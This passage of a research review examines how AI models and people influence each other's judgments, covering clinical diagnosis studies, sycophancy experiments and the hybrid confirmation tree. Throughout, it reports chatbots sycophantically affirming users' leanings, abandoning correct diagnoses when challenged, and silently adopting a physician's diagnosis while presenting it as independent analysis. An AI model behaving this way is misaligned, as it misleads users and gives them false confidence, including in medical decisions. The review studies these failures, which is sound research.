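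A rough way to tell whether the models were copying the experts is to check whether they adopted the right diagnosis more readily than the experts' other suggestions. After seeing the experts' list, Qwen3 without extended reasoning included the right diagnosis 44.2 points more often, and its overlap with the whole list rose by 48.5 points. Copying without much discrimination would produce about the same result. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model that already lists the right diagnosis in most runs has less room to improve on it than on the other items.

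Even if all of the gain came from better reasoning, much of it would do little to help the physician, who had already listed the right diagnosis. Physicians who have missed the diagnosis need the model most, but their input makes the model less likely to suggest it.

Suppose a physician lists the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 cases, and a model working alone lists it in 75% of cases, whether or not the physician has found it. If seeing the physician's list changes the model's rate by the averages Lopez and colleagues found, the rate rises to 95.4% when the physician has the right diagnosis and falls to 69.6% when the physician doesn't.

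| | Blind model | Model that sees the physician's list |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model lists the right diagnosis | 75 | 88 |
| Cases in which the physician or the model lists it | 92.5 | 91 |

If tested on its own lists, the model would score much better when shown the physician's answers. But the physician and the model together would find the right diagnosis slightly less often. For a model like GPT-4o, which lost 29.8 points, the bottom row would fall from 92.5 to less than 84. A model that sees the physician's list can still help by ranking the diagnoses better than the physician did, which this calculation doesn't include.

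### Openness to correction and resilience

Physicians can also argue with a model after it has answered. Ideally, the model would change its answer when the physician is right and keep it when the physician is wrong. Lopez and colleagues tested whether models do this. They asked each model to choose the most likely diagnosis from its own list. If it chose wrongly, they presented a physician's argument for the right diagnosis. If it chose correctly, they presented an argument for a wrong diagnosis that the experts had found hard to dismiss.

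Openness to correction, which Lopez and colleagues call corrigibility, is the share of wrong answers that the model changes to the right one after a correct challenge. Resilience is the share of right answers that it keeps after a wrong challenge. A model can score well on the first measure by accepting every challenge, or on the second by rejecting every challenge.

After seeing a human's answer, GPT-4o changed 100% of its wrong answers and 97% of its right ones. LLaMA 3.3 70B did much the same. GPT-5 with reasoning kept about 94% of its right answers but corrected only 26% to 28% of its wrong ones. Without reasoning, GPT-5 corrected 86% of its wrong answers and kept 54% of its right ones, so reasoning made it less likely to change its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

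What a physician can learn from the model's reaction depends on both its openness and its resilience. Suppose the physician and the model disagree and one of them is right. If the model switches, the physician should multiply the odds of being right by the model's openness divided by the share of right answers it gives up. If the model keeps its answer, the physician should multiply the odds that the model is right by its resilience divided by the share of wrong answers it keeps.

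| Model | Openness to correction | Resilience | If it switches, multiply the odds for the physician by | If it keeps its answer, multiply the odds for the model by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3.0% | 1.03 | (almost never happens) |
| Qwen3, without extended reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
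| Qwen3, with extended reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 1.8 | 1.1 |

A physician who persuades GPT-4o learns almost nothing, because GPT-4o would have agreed whether or not the physician was right. If GPT-5 with reasoning switches to the physician's answer, that is fairly strong evidence that the physician is right. If it keeps its own answer, the physician learns little, because it usually does so even when it is wrong. When GPT-5 runs without reasoning, its refusal to switch is stronger evidence against the physician's answer than its agreement is in favor of it.

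Final accuracy can also be misleading here. By the same figures, GPT-4o would end up right more often than GPT-5 with reasoning whenever the physician is right in more than about 55% of disputes, but it would do so by adopting the answer the physician already had before consulting it.

In 20 of the 21 configurations, models also switched more often for a plausible wrong diagnosis than for a weak one. But GPT-4o still abandoned a right answer 79% of the time when the physician proposed a diagnosis that experienced clinicians would not normally consider. Supporting reasons made some models easier to mislead. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up 46% of its right answers when the physician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, and 17% when the physician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up fewer with reasons (43%) than without them (74%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may examine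 stated reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as authoritative, though they didn't test this.

These percentages come from favourable conditions. The researchers challenged a model only if its list contained the right diagnosis, so a correct physician was asking it to choose a different diagnosis from that list. The arguments were also short and well written. A busy doctor's messier argument for a disease that the model hadn't listed might succeed less often.

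### Why models move towards the user

Researchers often attribute this behaviour to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of who is right. Everett and colleagues trace sycophancy to the way developers train chatbots, citing *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. Developers ask people to choose between answers, then train the model to produce answers that people are likely to choose. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

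Lopez and colleagues also blame how models are trained for consumer use, but they distinguish content steering from sycophancy. Users can see sycophantic agreement, but when a model lists a user's diagnosis as part of its own analysis, nothing on the screen shows where the diagnosis came from.

A model could also move towards the user's answer without any tendency to please, because a physician's list is evidence. A diagnosis that an expert has left out is probably less likely for that reason, and a human consultant would also take this into account. When Lopez and colleagues added a statement that the physician was unsure, the models recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost in listing the right diagnosis. This fits the idea that models treat the list as evidence, since a list is weaker evidence when the physician is unsure. It also fits sycophancy, because someone who admits to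 doubt is asking for less agreement.

Whatever its cause, the shift in the model's answer counts as distortion if the physician then treats that answer as a separate opinion. Both studies made this mistake easy, because the model was instructed to give an independent analysis and its output looked like one.

Patients can influence models in the same way physicians can. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) simulated patients who had wrongly diagnosed themselves. Six older models became less accurate, with drops of 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If the patient's diagnosis had not affected which mistakes the models made, a third of their errors would have matched it by chance, but 47% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The models that lost the most accuracy also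 copied the patient's mistake most often (a correlation of 0.97). A patient who uses such a model to check a wrong suspicion is therefore likely to hear the same mistake again, which is harder to notice than a different one.

For numerical questions, a researcher can use the weight of advice to measure how far a person's number moves a model's estimate, by comparing the model's average estimates with and without that number in the prompt. As with people, movement alone doesn't show anchoring. To show anchoring, the researcher would have to supply advice that contains no information.

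### A model that receives advice

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges, asking them which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then told the model that another model, trained on the same data, had chosen one of the two, and how often this advisor was right. The advisor didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree or disagree and set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

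The researchers could also remove a model's first answer from the conversation before it saw the advice, which is impossible with people because they remember their answers. The researchers still knew the answer and the model's confidence in it because they had recorded the probability it assigned to each option.

Most of the results concern Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which answered 2,000 questions under each condition. When its first answer was hidden and the advisor disagreed, it switched 85% of the time. On a two-option question, a rational judge whose errors are unrelated to the advisor's should switch only if the advisor's accuracy is higher than the judge's own confidence. Gemma switched even when its confidence was much higher than the advisor's accuracy.

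| Stated accuracy of the advisor | A rational judge switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The researchers told Gemma that the advisor was right 50% of the time on such questions, which is no better than a coin toss. Gemma should have ignored the advice, but it usually abandoned its answer even when it had been up to 77% confident. People in the experiments on useless advice made a similar mistake. The other rows probably understate Gemma's error, because an advisor trained on the same data would tend to make the same mistakes, so its advice should count for less.

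Overall, disagreement changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, while agreement changed it only about 10% more than prescribed. Studies of people, by contrast, usually find that they give advice too little weight.

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma switched its answer after disagreement only 39% of the time when its first answer stayed visible. Seeing that answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points when it received no advice, although the answer contained no new information. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias. They ruled out simple copying by asking Gemma which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its correct answer with a wrong one, Gemma changed the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left the correct answer in place.

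The two biases partly cancel each other out. After disagreement, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 percentage points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. Hiding a model's earlier answer therefore doesn't necessarily make the model a better judge of advice.

GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible. This seems to conflict with the experiments of Lopez and colleagues, where GPT-4o's own diagnosis was visible and it still deferred to the physician almost every time. Several differences between the tasks might explain this. The physician was a user and argued for a diagnosis, while the advisor in the latitude experiment was another model that gave no reasons.

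A model's confidence after such an exchange may be a poor guide to why it changed or kept its answer. Kumaran (2026) concludes in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that models' reported confidence reflects their commitment to an answer more than the chance that it is right. A physician who asks the model how sure it is could therefore get a high figure because the model has already stated the diagnosis, even if it took that diagnosis from the physician.

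## What happens when each side has seen the other's view

In an ordinary conversation, a person and a chatbot can influence each other. The person mentions which way they are leaning, the chatbot adapts its reply accordingly, and the person takes the reply as independent support for what they already thought.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that a model's advice can change a great deal when it talks with a user. In their experiment, 572 people decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some got no advice. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the charity all £97 in all 20 attempts. When it advised users, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as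 the human advisors' £36. It also affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

Users found the model more trustworthy and convincing than human advisors, but donations didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Even so, advice that matches what people already intend to do may make them more confident in their decision.

### False confirmation

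False confirmation occurs when a person treats agreement with their answer as independent support, even though their answer helped produce that agreement. It raises confidence without raising accuracy.

Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, each 60% sure, and 60 are right. They then consult a model that is right 80% of the time when it hasn't seen their answer. If the model agrees with someone without seeing their answer, that person should become 86% sure, because the odds rise from 1.5 to 6 (1.5 × 80/20). But suppose people state their answer first and the model always agrees. If they treat its agreement as independent, all 100 will become 86% sure, though 40 are still wrong. Those who ask again in a new conversation and count the second agreement the same way will be 96% sure.

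The people in this example reason correctly from a false belief about where the agreement came from. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general version of the result. Their user has some initial data d₀, picks a hypothesis in proportion to how likely the data make it, and tells the chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot then supplies new data d₁ of the kind one would expect if that hypothesis were true. The user applies Bayes' rule as if the new data came from the real world. Averaged over all the hypotheses the user might have picked and all the data the chatbot might have supplied,

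average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

On average, the conversation brings users no closer to the truth, but each user keeps receiving data that fit their own hypothesis and becomes steadily more certain of it. If the initial data make the right hypothesis 60% likely, about 60 of 100 users will pick it. After a long enough conversation, all 100 will be nearly certain, but only about 60 will be right.

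### A number puzzle with a helpful chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Wason introduced in 1960. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "each number is 2 more than the last". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and how sure they were of it. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

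| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However it liked | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot had about the same effect without instructions as it did when researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Someone who believed the numbers went up by 2 might see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the true rule. The example is accurate, but it can't reveal the mistake. In the last row, people became slightly more confident, although 94% of them were wrong.

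The experiment had no comparison group that saw only 2-4-6. Such a group might well have done no better than 5.9%, so the chatbot may have withheld useful evidence without making anyone worse at finding the rule than they would have been alone. The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well, because the chatbot's choice of sequence was the only new evidence anyone received. In a conversation about a pension or a tax bill, by contrast, a chatbot can agree with the user and still mention a fact the user didn't know.

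### Sycophantic advice that brought people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied a case where the chatbot has more to offer. They tested whether people who lean in opposite directions end up further apart after talking to a chatbot, as they should if it strengthens each person's existing leaning.

Each of the 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 decisions that economists and other social scientists often study, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, how much money to give a stranger, and how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. On about a third of the tasks, they then decided without a chat. On the rest, they first spent about three minutes with a chatbot, in a conversation that opened with a message including their leaning. Half of these conversations used a chatbot designed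 to resemble ChatGPT, and half used a more sycophantic version instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument favoured the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

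Without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The more sycophantic version reduced it by only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. They acknowledge that raising the subject of sycophancy just before asking for this prediction may have made the experts more pessimistic.

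In one conversation, agreement may have moderated a participant's choice. The participant was leaning towards keeping more of the $1,000 in savings. The chatbot said this made sense, then asked whether an 80/20 split would feel better, and the participant put $200 into shares. If they had been planning to buy no shares, this agreeable conversation would have moved them closer to the people who favoured shares.

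The result probably extends beyond the two models in the experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several from 2026. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic version.

### Confidence moved differently from choices

Conlon and Schwardmann recorded people's choices and also asked how sure they were. The table shows how each chatbot changed the results compared with no chat, in standard deviations.

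| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their beliefs about which side the best answer was on | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate as well as more certain, so at least some of their extra certainty was justified. Only seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, so the evidence on accuracy comes from those alone. On the other 23, people with opposite leanings might have moved closer together because they learned something or because the chatbot steered them all towards the same conventional choice.

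The more sycophantic chatbot did produce something like false confirmation. People's choices ended up about where they would have been without a chat, but each side became surer that the best answer lay in the direction it already leaned. The chatbot's benefit to accuracy is also doubtful, because the reduction in error shrank to 0.04 and was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for differences between participants and tasks. The rise in certainty stayed at 0.17.

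### Do users discount the slant?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and correct for it. In their model, the chatbot has some information about the best answer and adds a slant towards the user's leaning. The user subtracts the slant they expect and then moves part of the way towards what is left. The effect on two users with opposite leanings is

change in the gap = w × (2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap)

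where w is the weight that users give the chatbot's message. Suppose two users would answer 40 and 60, the chatbot's information points to 50, and its slant is 4. It recommends 46 to the first user and 54 to the second. If both expect the slant, both work out that the information points to 50. With a weight of 0.25, they settle on 42.5 and 57.5, and the gap shrinks from 20 to 15.

However, users who take the advice at face value also end up closer together. They move a quarter of the way to 46 and 54, which brings them to 41.5 and 58.5, a gap of 17. In this example, the gap would widen only if the slant were greater than 10, because the chatbot would then recommend something more extreme than the user's own answer. Convergence therefore doesn't show that people discounted anything.

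Better evidence comes from comparing people by how often they use AI. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who use them less often. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that less experienced users underestimate the slant. But the frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so perhaps they just gave the chatbot's messages more weight.

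The results for the more sycophantic chatbot help to separate these explanations. According to the formula, if frequent users only expect more slant, they should converge more than other people by the same margin with either chatbot. If they only give the messages more weight, that margin should vanish once the slant is large enough to cancel the chatbot's information, because the messages then have no net effect at any weight. The margin did vanish with the more sycophantic chatbot, where the gap shrank by 0.03 in both groups. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the question, but they fit greater trust in the chatbot better than greater skill at recognizing its slant.

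There is stronger evidence that people learned something from the ordinary chatbot. They converged more when it stated more checkable facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. These are only correlations, but they fit the improvement in accuracy.

Users would in any case find it difficult to discount the chatbot's slant towards their own views. As with an advisor who moves towards the judge's answer, they would need to know the size of the slant, and here it varied from task to task. A user who corrects for the average will correct too little when the slant is unusually large, which may be when the user is most mistaken.

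### Novices who didn't notice

Beginners may be especially bad at discounting, because they can't easily tell which parts of a reply are true. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, such as one that trained a model on badly unbalanced data. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then worked with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. With one program, the chatbot corrected their misconceptions, and with the other, a different chatbot validated them.

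With the correcting chatbot, students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the agreeing chatbot they achieved 5%, not significantly different from zero. They asked questions based on misconceptions at similar rates in both conditions, and were about equally likely to follow the advice. One student, who said afterwards "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", asked the agreeing chatbot about an irrelevant problem, received code for solving it, and spent several more turns trying to make that code run.

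Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable, and on average the students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. One student who did worse with the more agreeable chatbot thought this was because they had asked it poor questions. People who blame themselves for a chatbot's bad advice are unlikely to discount its next reply.

The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after the conversation. On a scale from −100 to 100, where higher scores mean more confidence in correct beliefs, they scored about 22 points lower after talking with the agreeing chatbot than with the correcting one. Among students who used language models heavily, the difference was about 4 points. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a comparison within a group of 24, for Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that experience helps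 people discount agreement.

Both chatbots differed from a typical assistant. Bo and colleagues had told one to be sycophantic, and a separate model with access to the solutions had identified the students' misconceptions for both. The correcting chatbot was therefore more like a tutor with an answer sheet. The researchers also encouraged students to ask about their own hypotheses, because in trial runs the two chatbots had behaved much the same when students only asked what was wrong with the code.

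Like the number puzzle, this experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, which may explain much of the apparent conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann. In their experiment, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. Without their no-chat condition, Conlon and Schwardmann would have reported that sycophancy drives people apart. All three experiments suggest that people do better with a less sycophantic chatbot, but only Conlon and Schwardmann's can show whether people would do even better with no chatbot.

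The experiments also differ in what the chatbot left out. Even the more sycophantic version in Conlon and Schwardmann's study raised some arguments against the user's leaning, and a person deciding how much to save can use those arguments even if they are incomplete. But a student who has misdiagnosed a program needs to hear that the diagnosis is wrong, and an agreeable chatbot is likely to leave that out.

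### Biases that people absorb over repeated rounds

People can also learn an AI's bias and carry it into later judgments. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) showed this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these judgments labeled 65% of new sets "more sad".

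The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human judgments were so inconsistent. When a program can't predict individual labels well, it can reduce its errors by guessing the more common label more often. To check this, the researchers trained the classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it answered "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight bias, its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

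Another 50 people then judged 300 sets with the classifier as advisor. For each set, they gave an initial answer, saw the classifier's, and could then change their own. Before working with the classifier, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of their initial answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first 50 sets to 61.4% in the last 50. People with human partners showed no such drift. The effect came partly from the classifier's more biased answers and partly from the label "AI". When the researchers presented the classifier as another person, that share reached only 55.3%.

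Answering first therefore doesn't keep a judgment blind over a long series. Von Felten and colleagues had the same problem with their simulated patients. Here, people also influenced the classifier, through its training data. It wasn't given the answers of the people it advised, but it had been trained on answers from similar people, and its output showed a human bias in a stronger form.

The same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and one that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms had equal influence by the researchers' measures, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot point out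 that learning from the biased algorithm may still have been reasonable if people had grounds to think it was better at the task than they were.

These results don't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's, because the two studies measured different things. A sycophantic chatbot slants its advice towards each user's leaning, while Glickman and Sharot's biased systems pulled everyone the same way. If people are all drawn towards the same wrong answer, the gap between them shrinks, which would look like convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann can rule out this kind of convergence only for the tasks with correct answers, where errors fell.

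### What the 30 decisions leave out

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had little reason to be attached to their first leaning. They had formed it minutes earlier, about a problem the researchers had given them, and in 86% of conversations they sent the researchers' opening message unchanged. They discussed each decision only once.

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm when a question touches on someone's identity. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic replies can make people less willing to repair a conflict and more trusting of the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the study compared a sycophantic AI with one prompted to be the opposite, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more willing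 to make peace without consulting an AI. They also cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which standard models had no effect on political attitudes, though models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge people sometimes did.

Repetition may matter more than the topic. Someone who suspects a colleague of working against them can bring the same suspicion to a chatbot every evening, with new incidents chosen because they seem to fit. In Batista and Griffiths's model, each agreeable reply would make that person more certain, whether or not the suspicion was true. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of conversation about a belief of their own.

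## Does keeping judgments independent reduce shared errors?

If people and models distort each other's answers, one remedy is to have each answer without seeing the other's answer, then combine the two with a fixed rule. Neither can then learn from the other, so this is worth doing only if the combined answer is more accurate than the answer of someone who has read the AI's advice.

### How well people decide with AI advice

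*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI advised and a person decided. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

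The combination of people and AI beat both alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
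| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at knowing when to trust the AI. People may also give every AI's advice about the same modest weight, which hurts their judgments most when the AI is much better at the task than they are.

The comparison is strict, because an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. The average loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

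An update suggests that the problem hasn't gone away. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though the gap was smaller without eight outlying experiments (g = −0.20). More capable AI may make such losses more common, because it outperforms people on more tasks.

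Neither review tests whether independence would help, since nearly all the earlier systems showed people the AI's answer before the final decision. Evidence also suggests that working with an AI can help. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who worked with a model did better than they did alone even on questions the model couldn't solve by itself, so they can't have improved just by adopting its answers. A rule that combines finished answers would lose that benefit, because it can only choose among answers already given.

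### Asking a second person instead

Berger and colleagues compared AI advice with the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge without seeing each other's answers and a second person settles any disagreement. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Every question, such as whether a mole was cancerous or a video was fake, had two possible answers.

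The researchers simulated the tree using recorded answers. For each case, they applied the rule to the AI's answer and the answers of two people who had judged without AI. They repeated this for every possible pair of people and compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

| Dataset | Tree's gain over advice, in percentage points | 95% interval | Cases that needed a second person |
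|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 6.7 | 3.0 to 10.3 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | 5.8 | 4.6 to 7.1 | 38% |
| Skin cancer, 20 dermatologists | 4.7 | −3.3 to 12.1 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | 4.6 | 1.1 to 7.8 | 42% |
| Skin cancer, 109 dermatologists | 3.3 | 1.0 to 5.7 | 33% |
| News headlines | 3.0 | −4.2 to 9.9 | 48% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2.2 | 0.9 to 3.5 | 20% |
| Book reviews | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 | 22% |
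| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.5 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.3 | 30% |

The tree did better in all ten datasets, though four of the differences could be due to chance. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), higher than the simple average of the ten gains (3.4), probably because the rearrest dataset supplied 62% of the cases. For a typical task, 3 points may be a better guess.

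### Why advice did worse

Berger and colleagues explain the difference with two formulas. Let h be the accuracy of a person alone and a the accuracy of the AI. Among cases where the person and the AI disagree, let r be the share of right advice that the person accepts and w the share of wrong advice. Then

accuracy of the tree = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − w) + (1 − h)ar

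The first term, which is the same in both formulas, covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. The formulas assume that all the judgments are independent and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

Across the ten datasets, people accepted correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. Suppose people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%.

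| | Share of cases | Tree gets right | Person with advice gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Only the person right | 15% | 11.25% | 12% |
| Only the AI right | 20% | 15% | 6.8% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 86.25% | 78.8% |

Almost all of the tree's advantage comes from cases where only the AI is right. In those cases, the second person agrees with the AI three quarters of the time, while a person who has already answered accepts its advice only a third of the time. The person who gets advice is slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

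People could fail in this way because they can't tell right advice from wrong, or because they are reluctant to accept any. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two problems. Discrimination, written d′, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and response bias, written c, measures how reluctant they are to accept advice of either kind:

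d′ = z(r) − z(w)

c = −½ [z(r) + z(w)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0. For the rates above, z(0.34) is −0.41 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Discrimination is therefore 0.43, where 0 would mean people accept right and wrong advice equally often. The response bias is 0.63, and a positive value means people tend to reject advice.

Persuading people to accept more advice would help only a little. With their discrimination of 0.43, the best response bias is about −0.67, at which they would accept 81% of right advice and 68% of wrong advice. This would raise their accuracy from 79% to 81%, still well below the tree's 86%. To match the tree with a neutral response bias, they would need a discrimination of about 1.35, three times as high. They would then accept 75% of right advice and 25% of wrong advice.

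The formulas correctly predicted which arrangement would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers estimated the accuracies and acceptance rates from the same data.

### Is it blindness or the second person that helps?

The tree both hides the AI's answer and brings in another person. In three of the datasets (rearrest, deepfakes and the smaller skin cancer study), people who received advice had first answered without it, so their first judgments were already blind. The two arrangements then differed only in who settled a disagreement, the person who had already answered or someone new. The tree's gains in these datasets were above average, at 4.6 to 5.8 points, so the benefit seems to come mostly from a fresh second judgment rather than from protecting the first one.

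A fairer comparison for the tree would also use a second person. Suppose people answer first, see the AI's advice, and pass the case to a blind second person whenever they reject the advice. With the numbers above, this arrangement would be right 85.7% of the time, almost as often as the tree, and would need the second person in 25% of cases instead of the tree's 35%. Berger and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

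The tree's advantage over advice also depends on how accurate the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people judged with and without AI, the researchers divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The tree beat advice by 8.0 points when the first person was in the bottom third and by 1.9 points when they were in the top third. But for first people in the bottom third, the gain was 17 points if the second person was in the top third, while the tree did 1 point worse than advice if the second person was also in the bottom third. Berger and colleagues recommend saving the best experts for disagreements, so a hospital would need them for only a minority of cases.

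### When the AI is wrong

When the AI was wrong, which is when people most need protection, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with AI advice and 17.2 points less often than people with no AI. The tree was right 10.4 points more often than people with advice when the AI was right.

In the tree, a wrong AI answer is overruled only if both people reject it. When the first person disagreed with a right AI, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, slightly below chance. When people who received advice had disagreed with a wrong AI, they kept their right answers 80% of the time.

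The second reviewers can't have copied the AI, because they never saw its answers. They made the same mistakes as the AI because the same cases were hard for both, as when the two radiologists mistook a blurred rib for a tumour.

People with advice did better on cases where the AI was wrong because they rarely changed their minds, whether their own answers were right or wrong. When the AI contradicted them, they kept 80% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones.

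The formulas don't capture this problem because they assume people are equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong. Suppose instead that people are right on 82% of the cases the AI gets right and 47% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy is still 75%, and the AI's is still 80%.

| | Tree, unrelated errors | Advice, unrelated errors | Tree, shared difficulties | Advice, shared difficulties |
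|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 94% | 84% | 97% | 88% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 56% | 60% | 22% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 79% | 82% | 78% |

Shared difficulties lower the tree's accuracy by more than 4 points and the accuracy of advice by less than 1, so the tree's lead falls from 7.5 points to 3.8, close to what Berger and colleagues measured. The first person and the AI are now both wrong in 10.6% of cases instead of 5%, so when they agree, they are right 86% of the time instead of 92%. The tree accepts these shared mistakes because no one else is consulted when the two agree.

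Keeping judgments blind thus prevents copying but not shared mistakes.

With differences of 10.4 and 11.9 points, the tree does better overall as long as the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. In these datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. But if an AI usually misses one rare cancer that dermatologists also find hard to diagnose, a clinic using the tree could miss more of those cancers even as its overall accuracy improves.

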